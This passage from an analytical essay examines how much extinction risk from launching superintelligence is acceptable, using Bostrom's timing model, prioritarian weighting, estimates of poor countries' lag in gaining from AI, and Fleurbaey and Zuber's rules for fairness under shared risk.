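Discounting future years at 3% lengthens Bostrom's 9.4-year wait to 11.3 years. If life after AI is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Adding some aversion to gambling with one's lifespan raises it to 8.4 years, by which time the risk is still 21%. In a more detailed model, safety research goes fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can test it. The best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is then usually to reach that point quickly and pause for a few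 months or years before deployment.

### Why priority shortens the wait

The best launch date differs from person to person. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait under the basic formula is 4.3 years for someone with 20 years left to live and 12.7 years for someone with 60. Old and sick people are more likely to die while waiting for the risk to fall. Bostrom argues that the poor should also favour an earlier date, because people whose lives are hard have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well.

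A prioritarian gives extra weight to gains in well-being for people who are worse off. This goes further than equity weights, which reflect only that a dollar does more for a poor person. In Bostrom's example, a hundred dollars might help a rich person who is out of cash and needs a taxi home as much as it would help a poor person, but a prioritarian would still rather give it to the poor person. If the old, the sick and the poor want an earlier launch of superintelligence, giving their interests more weight makes the best launch date for the world earlier.

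The claim that poor people have less to lose depends on a judgment about how much worse a year of life is in poverty, and the evidence on that is weak. The claim that they have less time left to live is easier to check, but it is also less certain than it seems.

Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. Poor countries have younger populations, however, so their people might have more years left on average. Bostrom accepts that this narrows the gap but says, without giving figures, that it doesn't close it. He estimates remaining life for the world as a whole by subtracting the median age from life expectancy at birth. The same method gives 44 years for Ghana (roughly 65 minus 21) and 36 for Japan (roughly 85 minus 49). The method is crude, but it suggests that whether people in the poorer country have fewer years left depends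 on which countries are compared.

If poor people have 35 years left to live and rich people 45, the basic formula puts their preferred dates for superintelligence only two years apart, at 8.3 and 10.3 years.

### Counting years as an advantage

A prioritarian also has to decide who is worse off, which depends partly on how long people live. Bostrom considers four ways of counting length of life.

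| What makes someone better off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years left | Mostly the old and sick | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Pulls it later |
| A longer life in total | People who would die young | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Reaching about 70 (the "full cup") | People who may not reach 70 | Significantly later |

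Bostrom rejects counting years already lived. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that lets them live to 50, and there is only one dose. It seems wrong to give the 10-year-old the stronger claim just for having lived less so far.

Counting total years treats the two alike. In rich countries, people around 80 have the shortest expected total lifespans, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and anyone who has reached 100 has already lived longer than most. Most people are well under 80, so this view gives the young less weight and favours an earlier launch. In poor countries, many children die in infancy, which lowers a newborn's expected total. Bostrom doesn't work out the overall effect there, although it matters a good deal when comparing countries.

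On the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond it adds little, so most of the 1,400 years count for almost nothing. The young have the most to lose from a failed launch, and they also get more weight because they have not reached 70.

This reverses Bostrom's result between young and old but not necessarily between rich and poor. If AI could give a 20-year-old in a poor country who would otherwise die at 60 ten more years that count, they would have 50 such years left instead of 40, and so would accept a 20% risk. A 20-year-old in a rich country who would reach 80 anyway would gain no years that count and so would accept no risk. Both figures ignore improvements in the quality of life. The poor person would still accept more risk than the rich one, but 20% is far below 97%.

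Bostrom thinks the full cup view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is decent evidence that life stays valuable after 70, but very little evidence that the thousandth year would be worth as much as the seventy-first.

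### Who gets the treatment

In every calculation in the paper, everyone receives the benefits of success. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but says that such questions "fall outside the scope of this paper". The LessWrong user smith sfu ca objected that elites might capture the treatments, that whole countries might be shut out, or that the treatments might spread slowly. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got 1,400 years of life, average life expectancy worldwide would rise by less than five hours, and the acceptable risk would be about 1 in 80,000.

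An average can also hide a good deal of exclusion in less extreme cases. Suppose each of the five people in the two-group example has 40 years left, and a successful AI raises that to 1,400 years for the rich person but adds nothing for the four poor people. The average rises to 312 years, so a risk of up to 87% is acceptable under Bostrom's simplest test. If each year of a poor person's life counts ten times as much as a year of the rich person's, the acceptable risk falls to 45%, and it keeps falling as the weight rises. When everyone gets the treatment, the acceptable risk is 97% whatever the weight. Priority for the poor is therefore a reason for caution when the gains go to the rich.

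We can use the timing model to test the effects of partial and late access. The table applies Bostrom's formulas, with a 3% discount rate, to two hypothetical people, a rich one with 45 years left to live and a poor one with 35. These figures accept Bostrom's premise that the poor have shorter life expectancies. The last column assumes that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Person | What a successful launch brings | Acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Preferred wait |
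|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | Life expectancy of 1,400 years, at once | 41% | 12.3 years |
| Poor | The same, at once | 48% | 10.2 years |
| Poor | The same, 10 years after launch | 34% | 13.6 years |
| Poor | The same, 20 years after launch | 22% | 17.6 years |
| Poor | Life expectancy of 60 years, at once | 20% | 18.3 years |
| Poor | Nothing | 0% | Never launch |

With full access, the poor person prefers a launch date two years earlier than the rich person does, as Bostrom argues. If treatment reaches the poor person more than about six and a half years late, the poor person prefers the later date. How long poor countries would have to wait is an empirical question, but six and a half years is not a long time for a new medicine to spread around the world. The existing gap in life expectancy is a reason to worry about a longer wait, since it persists partly because existing treatments don't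 reach everyone who needs them.

The argument is stronger when access is prompt but incomplete. The poor person still prefers the earlier date if success gives them a life expectancy of at least about 160 years, roughly a ninth of what the rich person gets. Better living conditions would also lead whoever received them to prefer an earlier date. And superintelligence might reduce other threats, such as war and engineered diseases, which would give even people without access to the medicine some reason to accept a risk.

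Without discounting, a delay in treatment reaching the poor barely changes the model's preferred wait before launch. If treatment arrived 50 years after launch, about three-quarters of the poor would die before receiving it, but the preferred wait would rise only from 8.3 years to about 9. This is because a one-in-four chance of living 1,400 years outweighs nearly everything else in the sum. A reader who doubts this result has equal reason to doubt the 97% figure.

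### Killing most people to benefit a few

Bostrom notes that the probability of extinction in the model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader pointed out that if AI killed 97% of people and gave the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years. Under the simplest model, this is better than the baseline of 40. The reader thought most people would find that deal monstrous. Yet it is arguably better than a 97% chance of extinction, since the survivors could have descendants.

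Bostrom replied that the simple model identifies only the conditions under which launching AI raises life expectancy, and that it was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out fairness and the possibility that extra years matter less to people who already have many. Bostrom added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. A lottery gives everyone the same chance but produces very unequal outcomes, which matter to some egalitarians.

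The reply is fair about the 97%, but the reader also pointed out that large risks are still acceptable under more cautious versions of the calculation. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when it reaches 32%.

Bostrom's point about outcomes also raises a problem for the prioritarian argument. When everyone shares both the risk and the treatment, people either all die or all live long lives, so outcomes are fairly equal. If rich countries keep the treatment for themselves, a successful launch produces the inequality that Bostrom says some egalitarians object to. The surgery comparison then fails too, because a surgical patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit, while people in poor countries would bear the risk without getting the treatment. Formal rules for prioritarian choice under risk differ on how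 to count such cases.

### Future people and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations. The omission is surprising because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. Häggström also expects Bostrom to deny responsibility for the conclusions by saying that they merely follow from the person-affecting view.

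Responding to similar criticism on LessWrong, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible mixture of views, so its implications are worth working out. He also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. Bostrom writes in the paper that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Examining a view without endorsing it is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it fits awkwardly with the paper's closing slogan about what to do.

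The omission makes a large difference. The LessWrong reader who objected to killing 97% of people also reran the basic timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait before launch grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. Even mild concern for future people therefore outweighs the few years by which priority for the poor might bring the launch forward.

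Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He suspects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and he argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a related objection by arguing that a patient can make the final decision about surgery and still want someone to analyse the trade-offs first.

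That answer works if the patients learn the terms before they decide. Most of the world's people live in poorer countries, so a majority would be hard to reach without them. By the table's figures, a poor person who expected treatment at once could reasonably agree to a 40% risk, while one who expected it 20 years late should refuse.

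## A 2026 estimate of poor countries' delay in gaining from AI

Whether poor people should accept Bostrom's gamble depends on how long the benefits would take to reach them. In August 2026 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, published an estimate of that delay for income rather than medicine. Rafael Latham-Proença, who makes grants there to speed up growth in poor countries, put the delay at ten years. By the end of the transition, it would leave people in developing countries with about a fifth of the income they would have had without the delay.

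A delay in poor people's gains from AI is a much weaker reason for caution on their behalf than the possibility that they never gain. If AI multiplies consumption by ten in the two-group example, the planner accepts a 36% risk of extinction when everyone gains at once, 32% when the poor gain ten years late, and 10% when the poor never gain.

### How ten years becomes a factor of five

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) treats an economy as a list of tasks, such as driving trucks and filing taxes, which either people or machines can do. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people. As machine costs fall, the automated share of tasks rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest tasks remain. In the leading economies, which here include China, automation takes 15 years and raises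 growth from 2% to 18% a year.

Most of the acceleration in growth comes late in automation. According to *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), the technical note behind the estimate, automating half of the tasks people now do would raise growth only to 7.7%. Automating the other half would more than double that rate.

Developing countries follow the same curve ten years later. The model compares two futures for the same people, one with the lag and one without it. Once automation is complete, AI adds 16 percentage points to annual growth, and people in the future without the lag have had ten more years of it:

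income gap = e^(0.16 × 10) ≈ 4.95

The gap reaches this size after 25 years, when the developing countries have finished automating too.

In the model, people in these countries become much richer with or without the lag. Their average income is about $4,200 today. The model's settings imply that after 25 years it would be about $108,000 without the lag, $21,700 with it, and $7,800 if AI added nothing to ordinary growth. Average income with the lag would therefore be about a fifth of what it would be without it, but still about five times today's level.

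The model covers 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China. In present value, the lag costs them about $1.2 quadrillion of income, or eleven years of current world output. Coefficient Giving equates the whole lag with 1.86 billion deaths, and each year of faster adoption with saving 115 million lives.

### An equity weight under another name

Those figures depend on a rule the funder uses for all its work on health and income. In Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness*, a 1% rise in income counts the same for everybody, and one unit is the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A dollar for someone who earns $500 a year therefore counts as 100 units. This is the equity weight with η = 1 and a reference income of $50,000.

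The weight is about 12 at an income of $4,200 and would fall below a half once the same people's income reached $108,000. The model accounts for this decline by adding up the logarithms of income instead of multiplying every future dollar by today's weight.

Equal percentage gains in income count equally for rich and poor only when η = 1. The forum post *We should value income doublings equally across time* calculates that at η = 1.87, doubling an income in Malawi counts about 75 times as much as doubling one in the United States.

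The 18% growth rate was calculated with a different η from the one Coefficient Giving uses to count the gains. Latham-Proença took the rate from a simulation by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, where long-run growth is (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / η. Here 0.50 is what a dollar of machinery produces in a year, 0.04 is people's impatience, and 0.10 is wear and tear. Korinek and Suh set η at 2. With Coefficient Giving's η of 1, the same formula gives growth of 36%. The headline figures therefore combine two values of η, one for saving and one for inequality, which is defensible but won't suit a reader who wants a single η throughout.

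The figure of 115 million lives is an economic loss converted into lives, not a forecast of deaths. Coefficient Giving values a healthy year of life at 100,000 units for everyone, or about two years of the person's own income. Estimates in the studies behind this value range from six months to ten years of income. A life counts as 33 healthy years. If a year of life were worth six years of income, as Jones assumes for Americans, the same economic loss would equal 38 million lives.

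Poor countries can adopt AI faster if they have electricity and cheaper loans, without anyone launching a dangerous system sooner. So although 115 million is about 1.4% of the world's population, it doesn't follow that getting AI to poor countries a year sooner is worth an extra 1.4% risk of killing everyone. That comparison also leaves out future generations. Coefficient Giving doesn't make this argument, and ranks faster catch-up second, behind preventing an AI catastrophe.

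### Reasons for the lag

Coefficient Giving lists four reasons why poor countries would automate later. AI is better at office work than at physical work, and economies such as Mali's depend more on farming and mining. Machines are expensive, and borrowing costs more in poor countries. Low wages reduce the savings from automation. If a robot costs $50,000 a year to run, replacing a worker paid $65,000 in Seattle saves $15,000, while replacing one paid $2,000 in Lilongwe, Malawi, loses $48,000. And machines need reliable power, internet connections and skilled managers, all of which are scarcer in poor countries.

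The robot example exaggerates the effect of wages. Latham-Proença notes that a Malawian accountant may earn a thirtieth of what a Seattle accountant does but also process fewer accounts, so the cost per account differs by much less. The formula for the lag uses this narrower gap:

lag = years for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If machines are ten times less cost-effective relative to workers in the poor country than in the rich one, their cost must halve about 3.3 times to close the gap. If it halves every three years, the lag is about ten years. Rapidly falling machine costs shorten both the takeoff and the lag, so under this formula a very fast takeoff is unlikely to come with a very long lag.

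Nobody has measured the cost disadvantage, so the ten-year estimate is based mainly on the history of earlier technologies. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. On average, a technology reached a country 42 years after its invention. The wait was shorter for recent technologies, and slow countries got the internet only about six years after fast ones and cellphones about eight years after. But after technologies arrived, non-Western countries used them about half as intensively as Western ones did, and that gap had widened over time. Latham-Proença adds a few years for this and treats lags of 15 or 20 years as real possibilities.

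More recent evidence on how intensively poor countries use new technology is more encouraging. In *How do new technologies diffuse*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies, including newer digital ones, and found that the gap in use was starting to close for technologies that appeared after 2000. Developing economies overall, however, were still at 53% of the advanced economies' level.

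### After the 25 years

The model stops when the gap stops widening. Coefficient Giving describes four things that could happen next. In the "plateau", growth stays high everywhere and the fivefold gap remains. In the "fade", AI's boost to growth is temporary, and poor countries close the gap because their boost ends later. In the "singularity", growth keeps accelerating and the gap becomes far larger. In the "convergence", poor countries grow faster than rich ones and catch up while growth is still high.

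The lag would be unimportant only if poor countries caught up with rich ones, and Latham-Proença doubts that they would by default. Poor countries can copy ideas for free, but in this model the gains come from machines that somebody has to buy.

The weakest assumption is that poor countries eventually get the same boost in full. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected that many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies such as electricity. Mali was about five times poorer than Britain in 1800 and is about 25 times poorer today. Latham-Proença agrees that the assumption is probably too optimistic but kept it for simplicity. If it is wrong, some of the gains counted as delayed will never reach poor countries.

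The estimate also depends on robots that can do most physical work. Latham-Proença concedes that without them the argument is much less important, and young workers in poor countries could specialize in the jobs that machines can't do. If only half of the remaining tasks can be automated within the period, the loss falls from 1.86 billion lives to about 690 million. If automation takes 30 years instead of 15, the loss falls to about 740 million. Growth of 30% under full automation would raise the loss to about 3.2 billion.

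The model leaves out trade, migration and the ownership of AI companies, and it treats 5.4 billion people as one average person. Latham-Proença calls the central number "too fragile for a literal bet", which is fair. The model is more useful for showing how quickly a short lag compounds when growth is fast than for predicting incomes.

### Evidence on who gains

Surveys show that poor countries use AI less than rich ones, and that the poorest use it much less. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. But visits per internet user in May 2025 were nearly 50 times higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones, according to the World Bank's data page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. An average lag of ten years may therefore be too long for Brazil and too short for Malawi.

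It isn't clear that the gap is growing. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), 24.7% of people in the Global North used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. The difference widened by 0.8 percentage points in six months, but use grew by about 8% in both regions, so the ratio between them barely changed.

How much a country uses AI is also a poor guide to how much it earns from it. *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (The Star, 2026) reports that the United States, home of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, ranked 21st in AI use in early 2026, with 31.3% of people using it. Americans could still receive much of the income because they own many AI companies.

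Estimates based on jobs differ on how evenly the gains will be spread. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), classifies 77% of African jobs as having little exposure to current AI, compared with about 45% in Europe. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies and 18.7% in rich ones, a much smaller difference. It also estimates that 4.5% of jobs in developing economies are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in rich ones.

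Growth forecasts suggest that poor countries will gain less unless their governments act. Under current conditions, Schindler and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity in sub-Saharan Africa by 0.2% over a decade. They call this "little more than a rounding error" in their IMF summary, published by IPS as *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026). With rapid adoption, the region's GDP could be about 4% higher. They also cite a global model by Cerutti and others in which advanced economies gain more than twice as much growth as less developed regions. The World Bank also expects much smaller productivity gains in developing economies if exposure and adoption stay as they are. These forecasts concern far weaker AI than Coefficient Giving's model does, so they are better evidence of how the gains would be divided than of their size.

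Poor countries may also lose an established route to growth. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) says that the most reliable way for a country to catch up has been to move workers from farms into export factories. Automation in rich countries removes the advantage of cheap labour, and AI also threatens call centres and basic coding. Rethink Priorities expects productivity gains to concentrate in already productive economies.

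Some gains would reach poor people even if their countries did not catch up. Weather forecasts by text message have raised crop yields in sub-Saharan Africa by up to 66%, according to the same report. Mobile money in East Africa reduced poverty even though it did little for productivity. Such gains would count in the two-group example because the planner cares about poor people's consumption, not about whether their country's economy resembles America's.

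### Acceptable risk when AI multiplies consumption by ten

The five people in the two-group example have a total utility of 20.79 today. If AI adds a total of G, the highest acceptable risk is

G / (20.79 + G)

With logarithmic utility, if only the rich person's consumption rises tenfold, G is 2.30 and the acceptable risk is 10%. If all five people's consumption rises tenfold, G is 11.51 and the acceptable risk is 36%.

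If the poor gain ten years late and the planner discounts the future at 2% a year, the gain to each poor person keeps e^(−0.2), or 82%, of its value. This gives a G of 9.84 and an acceptable risk of 32%.

The table adds a case in which the poor never fully catch up. Their consumption only doubles, leaving them permanently at a fifth of the tenfold level, much as in Coefficient Giving's plateau. The last row divides the rich person's gain of $360,000 a year equally among the five people, so each gets $72,000.

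| Who gains | Acceptable risk, η = 1 | Acceptable risk, η = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rich person, tenfold | 10% | 9% |
| The rich person tenfold, the poor twofold | 20% | 34% |
| Everyone tenfold, the poor ten years late | 32% | 48% |
| Everyone tenfold, at once | 36% | 53% |
| The rich person's dollar gain, split equally | 38% | 55% |

The column for η = 1.4 uses Jones's bounded function, which widens the difference between sharing and exclusion.

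Splitting the money nearly quadruples the acceptable risk without making the world any richer. It increases the acceptable risk slightly more than a tenfold rise for everyone would, and that rise would require 40% more money. Rich countries might not agree to such a split.

Changing the income gap has less effect. If the poor consume $2,000 a year instead of $4,000, the planner accepts a risk of 11% when only the rich person gains, 35% when the poor gain late and 39% when everyone gains at once. If they consume $8,000, the figures are 9%, 29% and 33%. Using Coefficient Giving's value of life, two years of income for everyone, gives higher figures in the same order: 19%, 50% and 54%.

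The 10% figure is suspect because the four poor people would refuse any risk on these terms. The planner accepts the risk for them because the rich person's extra utility outweighs the poor people's expected loss.

### Why a delay costs less than exclusion

In the example, four-fifths of the possible gain in utility would go to the poor. Excluding them would eliminate that share, while delaying their gains by ten years would reduce it by 18%.

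The 18% figure would be the same if AI produced decades of rapid growth instead of a single tenfold jump. The lag delays all of poor people's gains by ten years. With logarithmic utility and a 2% discount rate, each gain keeps 82% of its value, however fast the growth.

This seems inconsistent with a loss equivalent to 1.86 billion lives mostly because the two calculations cover different periods. Latham-Proença counts only the first 25 years and doesn't discount well-being. On that basis, with the model's settings, the lag eliminates about 80% of what developing countries would have gained from AI. The same lag eliminates 18% over an unlimited future discounted at 2%.

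The longer period is right for weighing extinction risk, because extinction would destroy the later years too. The shorter one makes more sense for a funder deciding what to do about adoption in the next few decades. A person can therefore think that speeding up adoption is among the best uses of charitable money and that a ten-year lag should hardly change the risk humanity accepts.

A longer delay or a higher discount rate moves the result only slowly toward the result for exclusion. If the poor gain 50 years late, the planner still accepts a 21% risk. With a ten-year delay and a 6% discount rate, the planner accepts a 26% risk.

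Considered separately, poor people who gained ten years late would accept a 34% risk, still more than the rich person's 28%. The delay would have to reach about 24 years before the poor became more cautious than the rich. With Bostrom's formulas, six and a half years was enough, because his poor person might die before the treatment arrived and the calculation used a 3% discount rate. The planner here counts whoever is alive when the gains come, and so leaves out the loss to people who die before then.

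This all holds only if the delay ends. If poor countries stay five times behind where they could have been, the table's figure is 20% rather than 32%. Poor countries' governments have good reason to ask for more than a forecast that the benefits will eventually arrive.

### The break-even share for small projects

The small project that adds 0.01 to total consumption breaks even when the poor get about 20% of the dollar gains. A little algebra shows how much that figure depends on the example's assumptions.

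Let s be the poor people's share of the dollar gains, and let L be their share of the unweighted money value of the lives at risk. The rich person's weight is 1 and a poor person's weight is w. Weighting multiplies the total gain by 1 + (w − 1)s and the total loss by 1 + (w − 1)L, so

weighted acceptable risk = unweighted acceptable risk × [1 + (w − 1)s] / [1 + (w − 1)L]

The fraction is above 1 whenever s is larger than L, so the break-even share is L whatever the size of the weights. Larger weights only move the answer further from the unweighted answer.

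The table shows how L changes with the income gap and η. The last column assumes that a year of life is worth the same number of years of consumption to everyone, so VSL rises in proportion to income.

| Each poor person's consumption | η = 1 | η = 1.2 | η = 1.4 | VSL proportional to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 37% | 28% | 21% | 44% |
| $4,000 | 20% | 11% | 6% | 29% |
| $2,000 | 9% | 3% | 0.2% | 17% |

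The lowest break-even shares shouldn't reassure anyone, since they are tiny only because Jones's function assigns so little value to poor people's survival. At η = 1.4 and $2,000 a year, it gives the poor person a utility of only 0.21.

We can compare the break-even share with evidence on who gains. Suppose again that the poor consume $4,000 and η is 1. The poor then get 20% of the dollar gains if their percentage gain is 62% as large as that of the rich.

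| Basis for dividing the gain | Poor people's percentage gain relative to the rich person's | Poor people's share of the dollars | Weighted acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentage gains | 100% | 29% | 0.17% |
| World Bank's shares of jobs that AI could boost | 87% | 26% | 0.16% |
| Break-even | 62% | 20% | 0.134% |
| Half the rich person's percentage gain, close to Cerutti and others | 50% | 17% | 0.12% |
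| IMF estimate for Africa under current conditions | 20% | 7% | 0.08% |

The second row assumes that every boosted job gains equally, and the last row compares Africa's 0.2% with an estimate of slightly less than 1% for the United States. These rough conversions fall on both sides of the break-even share, so equity weights would justify slightly more risk under the World Bank's job figures and considerably less under the IMF's current-conditions estimate.

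The case for less risk is stronger if VSL is proportional to income, as the OECD recommends assuming. The break-even share is then the poor's share of total consumption, so the weights lower the acceptable risk whenever the poor gain a smaller percentage than the rich. Even the World Bank's figures would fall just short of the break-even share.

The same rule gives a rough figure for the real world. The 5.4 billion people counted by Coefficient Giving earn about $23 trillion of the world's $110 trillion annual income, or 21%. If everyone else's income grew by twice the percentage that theirs did, this poorer group would receive about 11% of the added income, and equity weights would be a reason to accept less risk from AI.

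## Fleurbaey and Zuber on fairness when everyone shares the same risk

Any planner who adds up the utility of people now alive, as Bostrom's model does, would judge a 10% chance of human extinction no worse than the certain death of a random tenth of the world's population. Most people would probably say the extinction risk is worse. Some economists who care about inequality have a reason to say the certain deaths are worse, since extinction leaves nobody worse off than anyone else.

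Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber have done much of the work on this problem. They wrote about it partly because of a dispute over discount rates.

### Who pays and who benefits

The legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach argued that governments should discount the future effects of climate policy at the market rate of return. In reply, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), in *Climate Policies Deserve a Negative Discount Rate*, argued that the rate should reflect what money means to those who pay it and those who receive it, and that it could be below zero. The choice of rate matters a lot over long periods, since a dollar spent today has to return $16 in 200 years at a discount rate of 1.4% and $206 at 2.7%.

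The formula is in a companion paper by Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), *Discounting, Risk and Inequality*. If person i pays now and person j benefits t years later,

discount rate = (1/t) × ln(Wᵢ / Wⱼ)

where W is the value the planner puts on one more dollar for that person. With logarithmic utility, W is simply 1 divided by consumption. The table applies the formula to the two-group example, assuming that everyone's consumption grows at 2% a year for 50 years.

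| Who pays now | Who benefits in 50 years | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rich person | Rich person | 2% |
| Poor person | Poor person | 2% |
| Rich person | Poor person | −2.6% |
| Poor person | Rich person | 6.6% |

The negative rate means that a dollar for the poor person in 50 years is worth $3.68 of the rich person's money today. Even after those 50 years of growth, the poor person will consume only about a quarter of what the rich person consumes now.

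Uncertainty about growth can also push the discount rate below zero. Suppose consumption is equally likely to grow by 2% a year or to shrink by 1% a year, for everyone and forever. The discount rate for a sure payoff is then about zero over 50 years, −0.65% over 200 years and −0.86% over 500 years. It approaches −1%, the rate for the bad scenario alone, because a dollar becomes more valuable as people get poorer in that scenario, while its value shrinks to almost nothing in the good one. The average therefore depends more and more on the bad scenario.

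The same reasoning applies to the poorest people within each scenario. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that, in the very long run, the discount rate depends on the investment's highest possible return and on how badly off the worst-off people are in the worst scenarios. Their *Pour des taux d'escompte équitables* (2012) had already illustrated the importance of the poor with a climate model. A low rate is easier to justify for climate policies because they return more when the climate turns out badly and because the poorest people may be the most vulnerable.

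This long-run result is less helpful for AI. It holds only if every future person gets at least some minimum share of the investment's returns, and AI's gains might not reach everyone. It also gives no special emphasis to extinction, because a scenario without survivors has no worst-off people. A discount rate can't settle how much risk to accept, and Fleurbaey and Zuber acknowledge that when a policy changes the risk of extinction, its effects on future consumption may not be the most important ones.

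### What they object to in equity weights

Fleurbaey and Zuber don't reject equity weights. They object that the weights in earlier climate studies adjusted the damages but "do not directly incorporate equity considerations in the discount rate". The objection is partly about presentation, since a planner who weighted every cost and benefit by the recipient's consumption at the time would get the same answer without an explicit discount rate.

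Fleurbaey and Zuber's more serious objection is to the utilitarian sum from which the weights come, where η measures both how much people dislike risk and how much society dislikes inequality. In *Discounting, beyond Utilitarianism* (2015), they call this a confusion and propose separating the two. They use the utility function u to describe people's attitudes to risk, and add a function φ (phi) that the planner applies to utility. φ rises with well-being at a decreasing rate, which formalizes the prioritarian idea that Bostrom uses informally.

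The relative weight on a person's dollar then becomes

weight ∝ u′(c) × φ′(u(c))

Standard equity weights contain only u′. If φ is the square root, a dollar for the poor person in the two-group example counts 12.7 times as much as a dollar for the rich person, instead of 10 times. The adjustment is modest because the poor person's utility of 3.70 isn't far below the rich person's 6. It would be larger with a more concave φ.

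### Three ways to judge a risk

Under risk, a planner has to decide where to apply φ. The planner can apply it ex ante, to each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen, or ex post, to how people actually fare. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009), a working paper published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2010, proposes a compromise. In the formulas below, E is the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes, and n is the number of people.

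| Rule | What the planner maximizes |
|---|---|
| Ex ante prioritarian | Σ φ(E[uᵢ]) |
| Ex post prioritarian | E[Σ φ(uᵢ)] |
| Fleurbaey's expected equally distributed equivalent | E[φ⁻¹((1/n) Σ φ(uᵢ))] |

The equally distributed equivalent is the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual unequal distribution. To calculate it using square roots, the planner averages the square roots of people's utilities and squares the result. If Ann has a utility of 4 and Bob has 0, their average utility is 2, but the equally distributed equivalent is only 1. Fleurbaey's planner calculates this equivalent for each possible outcome and then takes the expected value.

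In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond devised a case in which the first two rules rank the options differently. A planner can give a prize worth 4 to Ann, or flip a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets it. The coin flip seems fairer. An ex ante planner prefers it, because each person's expected utility is then 2, and √2 + √2 is more than √4 + √0. An ex post planner and a planner who uses Fleurbaey's rule are both indifferent, because one person ends up with 4 and the other with 0 either way.

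Fleurbaey replies that if having had a fair chance matters to people, the planner should count it in their utility, an approach Broome has defended. The ex post rules then avoid Diamond's objection, but the planner still needs to know how much a fair chance is worth, which Fleurbaey leaves to future research.

A stranger problem with the ex ante rule is that it can lead a planner to choose a gamble they know they will regret however it turns out. With square roots, an ex ante planner prefers flipping the coin to giving Ann and Bob 1.5 each, but prefers 1.5 each to either result of the flip, Ann getting the prize or Bob getting it. Fleurbaey's example is a change in climate that will help either the tropics or the high latitudes, badly hurt the other, and leave the world worse off in both cases. If everyone's prospects looked as good as before, an ex ante planner would judge the change harmless.

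The ex post rule goes wrong when there is no inequality. Suppose all five people in the two-group example were rich, and AI would either multiply their consumption by ten or kill them all. Each of them would accept a risk of up to 27.7%, but an ex post planner using square roots would accept only 15%. At a 20% risk, the planner would therefore overrule their unanimous wish to go ahead. The square roots are meant to reflect concern for equality, but these five people would be equal in either outcome.

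Fleurbaey's rule avoids both problems. When everyone is equally well off in every outcome, the planner follows their expected utility. When the final distribution is known in advance, the planner behaves like an ex post prioritarian. Fleurbaey proves that any planner who never chooses an option they are certain to regret, and who respects unanimous preferences when everyone is equal or nothing is uncertain, must in effect use a rule of this form. The utilitarian sum is the special case in which φ is linear.

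### Dying together or separately

Suppose Ann and Bob each have a utility of 4 and each face a 50% chance of death. The expected number of deaths is one, but this could come about in different ways.

| How the deaths occur | Chance that nobody dies | Chance that both die | Score under Fleurbaey's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one dies | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Each lives or dies separately | 25% | 25% | 1.5 |
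| Both live or both die | 50% | 50% | 2 |

Ex ante and ex post prioritarians are indifferent among the three options because they consider each person separately, and each person's chances are the same in all three. Fleurbaey's planner prefers the shared risk because it never leaves one person dead and the other alive.

In a large population of equally well-off people, using square roots, a 10% risk of extinction lowers the expected score to 90% of the original. If a random tenth of people are certain to die instead, the average square root falls to 90% of its original value, and squaring it gives a score of 81% of the original. Fleurbaey's planner would therefore accept up to a 19% risk of extinction to avoid the certain loss of a tenth of the population.

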